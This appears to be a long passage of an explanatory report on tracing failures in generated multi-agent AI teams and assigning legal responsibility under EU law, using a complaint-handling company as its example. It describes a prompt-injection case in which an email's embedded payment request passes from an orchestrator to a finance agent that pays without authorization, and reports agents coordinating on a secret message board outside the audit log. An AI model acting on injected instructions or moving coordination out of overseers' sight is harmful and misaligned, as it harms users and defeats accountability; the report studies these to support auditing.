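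A trained classifier is a riskier choice for generated teams because its training may not have included their structure. When Duan and colleagues tested theirs on agent frameworks absent from its training, it was right for 49.0% of the logs, compared with 49.4% for always naming the last step. Its accuracy was higher, at 55.0%, when every framework counted equally.

For now, these methods are most useful for making a shortlist of likely errors. On 126 short logs of natural failures, the classifier's top three steps included the marked error 77.8% of the time. Three random guesses would have included it 34.6% of the time, because the logs averaged fewer than nine steps.

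### Failures without one decisive step

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs of customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks. For each point in a run, they tested whether the correct actions could still have produced the right final state. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, contained an action that made this impossible. In the others, the agent stopped before finishing, and by convention they labeled the stopping point as the decisive step.

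Such labels can make an attribution method look much better than it is. In three sets of runs where agents mostly gave up, a method that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. The share of failures with a real point of no return varies widely: 2% for retail tasks and 36% for airline tasks with the same small Llama model, and 63% to 87% for GPT-4.1 on a newer version of the benchmark.

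At the complaint company, emailing a file to the wrong customer is a decisive step. If the team never answers a customer, the only thing to point to in the log may be the place where an agent should have acted.

Experts can also disagree about what went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every faulty step in 289 logs, and they disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them.

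*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much closer agreement. Its three annotators scored 0.91 for customer-service logs and 0.67 for long programming logs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They looked for a single earliest mistake, while In and colleagues' experts could mark any number of steps. Customer-service tasks also come with written policies, which leave less room to disagree about what the agent should have done. A company with clear refund rules will probably have fewer of these disputes.

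The cause may also be missing from the log. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that many commercial models hide their reasoning, so the original error may occur there and appear in the log only several steps later.

### Faults in the design and faults in one agent

An auditor may correctly identify the agent that made an error and still choose the wrong repair. If the drafting agent wrote a wrong amount because it never received the ledger, replacing it with a better drafting agent won't fix the problem.

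MAST, a 2025 classification of team failures, is useful here because it doesn't assume that one agent is at fault. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), its makers used grounded theory, building the categories from the logs instead of starting with a fixed list. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the result as 14 types of failure from more than 1,600 logs, and reports that poor design and coordination do as much harm as the errors of individual models. *Dittany* (2026) gives three broad areas, listed in the first column below. The other columns apply them to the complaint company.

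| Area in MAST | What happened | A fault in the design if | A fault in one agent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | A refund went out without a ledger check | No role mentioned the ledger | A role required the check and the agent skipped it |
| Alignment between agents | The drafter didn't know that the company owed £40 | The script passed on only part of the summary | The reader found the £40 and left it out |
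| Verification and termination | The reviewer passed a wrong amount | The reviewer had the draft but not the ledger | The reviewer had both and missed the difference |

MAST's categories describe whole runs, so an auditor can't use them alone to find the step that caused a failure. To choose between the last two columns, she needs the roles, permissions and messages from the composition record.

The right repair also depends on who designed the team. A fault in a fixed design affects every complaint of the same kind, so it tends to recur, and an engineer can repair it once. A faulty generated design may never appear again, so correcting its script helps only if the company reuses the design. Otherwise the engineers have to change the generator's instructions, or add a rule to the program that checks its designs, and then sample new designs to see whether the fault has become rarer.

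### Changing one step and running again

An entry in that table is only a suspicion until someone tests it. In a causal test, engineers keep everything before the suspected step, change that step, rerun everything after it and compare the results. To find out whether the missing ledger affected the result, they keep the reader's and drafter's saved work, give the reviewer the ledger, and rerun the reviewer and the sender with an email tool that sends nothing.

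Claude Code's relaunch rules suit this kind of test. An engineer can edit the reviewer's prompt in the script and relaunch the script. The agents before the reviewer return their saved results, and the reviewer and everything after it run again.

One rerun proves very little, because agents vary from run to run. If the reviewer missed this error 60% of the time, it would catch it in 40% of runs without any change. An engineer who added the ledger and saw one successful rerun might wrongly conclude that the ledger had fixed the problem.

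The engineers therefore have to run both versions repeatedly. If the letter is wrong in 3 of 5 runs without the ledger and in 1 of 5 with it, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. If it is wrong in 12 of 20 runs without the ledger and in 3 of 20 with it, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time.

In Claude Code, if the engineer tests the team without the ledger by relaunching an unchanged script twenty times, the reviewer returns the same saved result each time, so the twenty launches count as one observation. Adding a different trial number to the reviewer's prompt for each launch would force a new run. The prompts with the ledger should then include the same trial numbers, in case the numbers affect the answer.

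*CARE* (2026) describes this kind of testing for customer-service agents in production. Where possible, the system replays a failure while independently varying the model, the written procedures and prompts, and the tools. A change to the procedures shortly before a failure doesn't prove that the procedures caused it. If the tests can't isolate a cause, the system records several causes or "unknown". The company uses the findings to train its model, so a wrong diagnosis could teach the model to work around a broken tool.

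Researchers have also used causal tests to build and check attribution methods. DoVer, which *Dittany* describes, intervenes at a suspected step and reruns the task to check whether that step caused the failure. *AgenTracer* used replays with changed steps and planted faults to label failures for training a small model. Luo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA flags would make the runs succeed.

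Changing one step at a time can still miss a real cause. Suppose two agents each send the drafter the wrong address, and either message alone would have been enough to make the letter wrong. Correcting only one message doesn't fix the letter, so testing each message separately would make it look as if neither agent caused the error.

### Audita

Du and Chen's Audita, from August 2026, handles such cases by testing sets of messages together. It also protects the log so that nobody can shift the blame by editing it afterwards.

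Each agent signs its messages, names the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect the message should have. A recorder seals the messages into a log that others can check for changes. After a failure, the company states the harmful outcome as a condition that a program can test, such as "the reply contains another customer's address". Audita then discards messages whose effects never reached that outcome. Among the rest, it searches for the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the harm, and reruns each one to confirm it. The score for each set is:

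responsibility = 1 / (messages that must change + messages held as they were)

If changing one message would have prevented the leak, the agent that sent it scores 1. If two agents independently sent the wrong address, both messages have to change, so each agent scores 1/2. Some causes show up only when the program holds other messages as they were, and those held messages also count in the formula. An agent's final score is its highest from any set, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. A missing message can also be a cause, such as a reviewer's failure to stop the letter.

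Audita separates causing harm from breaking a rule. A drafter that faithfully copied a wrong address helped cause the leak, but may have fulfilled all its duties. Du and Chen prove that an agent whose recorded conduct complied with its registered duties is never found culpable, even if others conspire to make it a cause. They also prove that no one can get a clean acquittal by deleting evidence, because the gap stays visible and widens the range of possible scores.

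The guarantees depend on three assumptions. The first is that engineers can repeat the run exactly, with the same model weights, fixed random seeds and one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. The second is that agents influence each other only through the recorded messages. The third is that nobody steals a signing key, though the guarantees still hold if an agent with a valid key misbehaves, however badly.

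The complaint company would fail the first condition if it rented its model from a supplier that doesn't offer exact repetition. It would then have to repeat the tests and accept a statistical result. It would fail the second condition if its agents used a secret message board, as OpenAI's agents did in July. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but never assigned too much to anyone.

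In tests on teams solving school mathematics problems, Audita's responsibility scores had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a model that read the log and named a culprit. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the agent that combined the solvers' answers were responsible, so naming one culprit would have left out the other. That finding depends partly on the duties Du and Chen gave the combining agent. In another experiment, changing only the duties reversed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases. For a generated team, the company would have to decide who writes each agent's duties, because a generator that wrote lenient duties could make almost any conduct compliant.

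In 300 simulated accidents where no one was at fault, Audita identified no culprit, while the models that judged from the logs named one every time, even though their prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer. An auditor who asks a model which agent was responsible should therefore expect it to name one even when no agent was at fault.

All this evidence comes from simulations. The exact search also slows down quickly, because each additional suspect doubles the computation, and it takes a second with about eight. Audita must also be able to rerun events. On Who&When's logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, no better than the 41% to 51% that ordinary model judges achieved.

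### When only the text is left

Sometimes no log is available. A customer may forward a letter that several agents wrote, but the company has deleted its records or a supplier has refused to share them. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace authorship in such cases, called implicit execution tracing.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others as the agent writes, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, and the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy on two sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems. An auditor with a list of all the keys checks which key's pattern best fits each stretch of text. Where the best fit changes, one agent probably stopped writing and another began.

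With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two older marking schemes, which the researchers adapted for comparison, got 74% to 84% right. Language models guessing from the text alone got 19% to 32% right.

A record of which agent wrote each message doesn't necessarily show which agent caused the failure. The researchers also took logs from Who&When, removed the agents' names and asked a model which agent was responsible.

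| How the model read the log | Names present, no marks | Names removed, no marks | Names removed, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

Without names or marks, the model could almost never identify the responsible agent. The marks brought accuracy back to between 21% and 25%, so the model was still wrong most of the time.

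The method also needs cooperation in advance. Every agent has to add its marks honestly, and the researchers didn't test it against agents that remove or forge them. The company would need control over how its model picks tokens, which many suppliers don't offer. For a generated team, the company would also have to register a key for each new agent.

Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the marks. If the complaint company's reviewer rephrased the whole letter, the text might carry only the reviewer's pattern. Even if the drafter's marks survive around the wrong address, they can't show that the drafter copied the address from the reader.

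## Deciding which people and organizations are responsible

An auditor may trace a leaked address to the reader agent, but an agent can't pay compensation, answer a regulator or change how the company works. She may also have the wrong agent, since even the best methods for tracing failures pick the wrong step more often than the right one. Either way, she has to ask which people and organizations put the agent where it could do harm.

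Du and Chen organize Audita's findings around four questions from the law of negligence: what a party had to do (duty), whether it failed to do it (breach), whether the failure made a difference (causation), and what damage the outcome caused (harm).

A person can breach a duty without causing the harm that follows. Suppose a manager at the complaint company has to review the generator's permissions every month and skips October's review. In November, an engineer lets the generator grant access to email for the first time, and the leak happens a week later. The manager breached a duty, but October's review would not have prevented the leak because the generator did not yet have that permission.

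Du and Chen had factories in mind, where the machine vendor, the algorithm supplier and the factory operator all have reason to blame each other. They intend their findings to inform human and legal judgment. People have to decide who owes which duty before a program can check whether those duties were met.

### What each party could foresee and control

| Party | With a fixed team | With a generated team |
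|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Knows that its model sometimes confuses records, but has no say in the company's design | Has the same knowledge, and its model now also writes the design |
| Maker of the orchestration software | Sets the default permissions and logging, whose effect the company can check before launch | Sets the same defaults, which now apply to agents that nobody at the company has seen |
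| Complaint company | Can read, test and change the whole design | Can limit the generator, sample its designs and switch it off, but can't study every design |
| Employee who gave approval | Read the design that she signed | Approved the generator, or one script among hundreds |
| Customer who complained | Can't see or change the team | Still can't see it, though her wording may affect the design |

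The company has the most control under both arrangements, but with a generator it decides what a team may do instead of specifying the team's members and structure.

A company's suppliers now matter more because a supplier's model may decide whether one agent should have access to both records and email, a decision an engineer used to make. If the company told the model to keep the two separate and it didn't, the company has its own complaint against the supplier. The supplier can reply that the company could have enforced the separation in software, and that it had warned customers about unexpected decisions, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.

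The maker of the orchestration software bears more responsibility when its documentation is wrong, because a company using the software can't be expected to foresee a risk that the documentation rules out. PromptArmor found such an error in Claude Code's documentation on the permissions of workflow agents.

The employee who approves scripts is the easiest person to blame, though she often has the least control. If she has a minute for each of 480 scripts a day, her approval is weak evidence that she checked them properly. The company chose that workload, so it should be held responsible for the problems she predictably misses.

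### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed for what a machine does if it keeps learning while in use. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. A learning machine's behaviour depends on the inputs it has received since it was made, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict it or be held responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that its usual concepts can't fill.

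The argument applies easily to generated teams. Nobody at the complaint company wrote the case resolver, expected it or saw it before it ran.

The main reply is that whoever chose to leave the structure open is responsible for that choice. Someone who lets a dog loose beside a busy road can predict that a car might swerve, even if she can't predict which one. Likewise, the company didn't need to foresee the case resolver. It only had to notice that its generator could give one agent access to both records and email, which one written rule would have prevented.

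Sampling strengthens this reply. If engineers check 300 designs and find one breach, they can expect about 33 breaches in a month with 10,000 complaints. They can't call the next breach a surprise, even though they don't know which customers will be affected. A company that could have sampled its generator's designs but didn't has chosen not to learn the breach rate.

The reply works less well for a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, or when several parties each left something open. The model's developer may have trained the generator to grant tools freely, the software's maker may have let new agents inherit permissions, and the company may have accepted the default settings. Each choice might look reasonable alone. Even where the reply identifies someone who must answer, her fault may be slight compared with the harm, so Matthias is right that severe blame would often be unfair.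 Some laws, however, make a party pay compensation without proof of fault.

### From a person to the last agent

To find out who made the relevant choices, an auditor has to trace authority down the chain that Surapani and colleagues describe, from a person through the company and its agents to the tools. Authority should never grow from one step to the next. For example, a customer can ask for help with her own account, so nothing further down the chain should be able to open someone else's.

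A user's restriction can easily get lost when one agent passes a task to another. In one example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. Every identity check succeeds, including the payment service's check of the finance agent's credentials, so the service pays even though no person authorized a payment.

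Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for cases where a known program acts with valid credentials, but nobody can trace its actions to a task a person authorized. They consider such actions more dangerous than ones with no credentials, because they look legitimate.

Gaps in the records can also hide a supplier's involvement. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that picks a third-party add-on during a run, which then calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log contains the agent's call, but not which other agent delegated the task or that the add-on was chosen during the run. A company with a fixed team would have a list of its add-ons, but a company whose agents choose their own may not know that there is another supplier to question.

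A complete chain of parent identifiers can still fail to lead to a responsible person. At the complaint company, a program starts a team whenever an email arrives in the complaints inbox. An auditor who follows the parent identifiers in the composition record will therefore end at that program, which can't be held responsible. The customer who sent the email started the run in a sense, but she didn't authorize the company's methods. The company has to name a person who is responsible for whatever the program starts.

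That person could sign her approval digitally. Surapani and colleagues explain that a signature proves the holder of a key approved something, but not that she understood or intended the particular email that followed. They don't think more cryptography can solve this.

It helps if she approves something specific. Surapani and colleagues describe an "authorization envelope", a set of limits that a program can check. For one complaint, it might allow agents to read only the customer's record, email only the address on file, and work for no more than a day. If a leak happens within these limits, the person who set them has to explain why they were so wide, and if it happens outside them, whoever had to enforce them has to explain why they didn't hold.

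It is not known how many companies could trace a chain of responsibility, but in a survey cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments.

The survey supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 285 responses in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing human and agent identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 28% could trace actions to "a human or system", so a company that could trace an action only to an inbox program might have counted itself among them. But the full results in *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) include another 46% that could trace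 actions in some environments. Only 9% couldn't do it at all, and 16% were unsure.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey commissioned by another vendor, similarly reports that 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. The problem is probably common, but the vendors that commissioned these surveys benefit if it appears to be.

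### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. According to the definition reprinted by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If some of the complaint company's customers live in the EU, the Act can apply, and the company would be both a provider and a deployer because it built its own team around a rented model.

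The duties on logs and oversight cover only high-risk systems. These include both safety components of certain products and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and judging whether people are creditworthy. Surapani and colleagues note that a system in one of these fields can be exempt, for instance if it only does preparatory work, but never if it profiles people. Ordinary complaint handling isn't in Annex III, so these duties probably don't bind the complaint company. They would matter to a lender whose complaint team also decided whether customers could keep their credit.

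| Article | Duty for a high-risk system | What it leaves open about changing teams |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Whether the log has to list each run's agents and permissions |
| 14 | People must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override it and stop it | Whether anyone has to see a new design before it runs |
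| 26 | The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | What the instructions must contain if the team differs each time |

None of the three articles mentions a team whose members change. Article 12 comes closest, because it requires logs that help identify situations that may lead to a "substantial modification" of the system. A provider who thinks a new team could count as such a modification therefore has a good legal reason to record which agents were on it.

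According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must keep logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. If a supplier hosts the orchestrator and stores the log, the deployer may have little to keep unless its contract gives it a copy. The deployer must also suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a serious enough risk, and inform the provider and the authorities. It is fairly clear what to suspend when the team is fixed, but suspending one bad design from a generator does not help if the generator can produce another for the next complaint.

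These articles don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes them apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Du and Chen mistakenly wrote in August 2026 that the obligation to record events was already in force. The Act was in force by then, but this obligation did not yet apply.

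Companies preparing for those dates have little technical guidance so far. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others were still in development.

### Whether a new team is a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment. If another company makes the modification, that company takes over the provider's role and duties.

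The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page covers a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the purpose it was assessed for. Because the definition leaves out changes that were "foreseen or planned", a provider can have the generator assessed along with a stated range of teams it may build. Counting every new team as such a change can't be the right reading, because a high-risk version of the complaint system would then need 10,000 assessments a month.

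It is harder to decide how wide that range should be. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report with support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, notes that providers make a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could try to cover "any team that the generator may write", but an assessment that broad would show almost nothing about safety.

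A better assessment would describe limits that software enforces, such as a ban on combining access to records with access to email. New teams within those limits would be planned changes. A case resolver with both permissions would fall outside them and could count as a substantial modification if the breach affected the system's compliance. This interpretation is consistent with the text but isn't stated in it. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

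The Act also has an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes in advance. It is unclear whether this exception covers a generator, because its model may stay the same while it produces different teams.

Changes that don't matter alone can also matter in combination. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and two of the others use its score. Its provider makes a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, but the later systems now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on. A ward monitor could start missing patients whose condition is worsening, even though nobody had changed the monitor. A generator that connects approved agents in a new way could have the same effect. The Act's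 definition of a substantial modification concerns a change to "an AI system" and doesn't settle who has to assess the combination.

The European Commission has at least addressed combinations of components in its guidance on what counts as high-risk. It opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons reads the draft as requiring that components which jointly influence a decision count as one system. The law firm Arthur Cox also reads it as treating agentic systems as a whole. On that reading, a lender couldn't escape the rules by dividing a credit decision among twelve agents. But the draft covers whether the whole system is high-risk, which doesn't determine whether rewiring the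 agents creates a new system.

A generator might even move a system into the high-risk category by itself. Suppose it handles a disputed charge by creating an agent to judge whether the customer is likely to pay her debts, though nobody at the company decided to assess creditworthiness. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. CERRE argues that this rule fits poorly when the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour, and asks for guidance on who is responsible. The reply to Matthias suggests that the company is, because it could have limited the kinds of agent its generator may create, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

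Older systems raise a similar problem. Under the amended Act, most high-risk systems already in use before the new dates come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A lender could put a generator into service in November 2027 and argue that its design has never changed, even though it writes a new team every few minutes. The amending regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for the bodies that carry out assessments, but that entry includes no test for when a team becomes a new system.

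### Compensation for the people harmed

For the leaked address, data protection law matters more than the AI Act. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the very similar British version, the complaint company is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. It normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A customer who suffers damage because the company broke the rules can claim compensation. To avoid liability, the company must prove that it wasn't in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

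None of this depends on whether people or a model designed the team, so the company can't answer the customer by blaming the model. It may be able to recover money from a supplier afterwards, but Surapani and colleagues note that companies have no shared way to combine evidence when a workflow crosses several organizations.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers only death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. According to its introductory text, a privacy infringement alone isn't enough. The customer therefore couldn't claim under the directive just because a stranger received her address,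 but she might be able to if that person used the address to find and injure her.

She would then benefit from its rules on evidence. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, if she shows that they are likely. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

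These rules matter more when the team is generated. The customer's lawyers can ask for the script and composition record if the company saved them. If it didn't, the records aren't at its disposal, so it is unclear whether failing to produce them triggers the first presumption. Her lawyers could still argue that the missing records make proof excessively difficult, and the company would have little evidence for a rebuttal.

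The directive also partly answers Matthias. Courts have to consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features. According to the introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes, so unpredictability alone is not a defence. But the directive doesn't mention agent teams, so a court would have to decide whether a team that a generator writes for one task counts as a new feature, a modification or the product working as designed.

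A company that keeps logs for only the six months the AI Act requires could lack evidence if it is sued later, because a claimant under the directive generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible party. To avoid storing personal data that long, the company could keep the script, permissions and hashes for longer than the customers' statements.

### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

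Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organizations should limit risks beforehand, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Surapani and colleagues say it also lists traceability and auditability as requirements. Because the framework is voluntary, it can't establish who must pay if a company follows it and a new design still causes harm.

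The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidance, is at an earlier stage. One of its centres published a concept paper on identifying and authorizing agents. According to Surapani and colleagues' summary, companies' existing audit systems weren't built for agents that delegate to each other, and logs need protection from the agents themselves. In February 2026, NIST also began an initiative on standards for agents. This work could help a company trace the case resolver's authority back to a person, but it doesn't impose duties or determine which party is liable.

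### Settling duties before the first complaint

Since the official texts leave so much open, the complaint company has to assign some duties itself. One manager should be responsible for what the generator may do, including the types of agent and the permissions it can combine. An engineer should be responsible for the software that enforces those limits. Reviewers should be responsible only for designs they had time to read, so someone else has to be responsible for their workload.

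The company needs contracts with its suppliers that provide notice before the model changes, access to hosted logs, and accurate documentation of how new agents get their permissions. For high-risk systems, Article 25 already requires a written agreement with most suppliers of components and tools, and the July amendments added fines for breaking this requirement. For other systems, companies have to negotiate these terms, and a small company may not get them from a large supplier.

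### What each party could show about the leaked address

Suppose first that the fixed team sent the email. The company can produce version 14 of the design and its test results, and can name the engineer who wrote it and the manager who signed it. The log shows that the reader opened the wrong file because the look-up tool searched by surname. This evidence makes responsibility clear, but it also proves that the company's own design was faulty and that every letter since version 14 may contain the same mistake.

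The model's developer can show that the company chose the tool and wrote the roles. The maker of the orchestration software can show that the software worked as documented. The manager can show which design she approved and whether anyone had told her that the tool searched by surname.

Now suppose a one-off case resolver sent the email. If the company kept good records, it can produce the script, the agent's permissions, the generator's instructions, the limits in force that day and the results of its sampling. These would show whether the generator broke a limit or the company had never set one. If the company had prohibited the combination but the software allowed it, the software's maker may have to explain why. If the company had never prohibited it, the manager in charge of the limits has to answer for the email, even though she never saw this design.

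The model's developer will find it harder to deny a part in the design, because its model wrote it. It can still cite the warnings it gave and point out that the company could have enforced the separation. The employee who approved the generator months earlier can show what she saw at the time if the company recorded it. Otherwise, the only record may be her name on the approval of a system that has since written tens of thousands of teams.

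If the company kept only the email, it can't tell which of these accounts is true or check whether teams that no longer exist sent similar letters to other customers. The customer whose address leaked is in much the same position as with the fixed team. She needs the email and evidence of the harm it did to her, and under data protection law the company then has to prove that it wasn't responsible.
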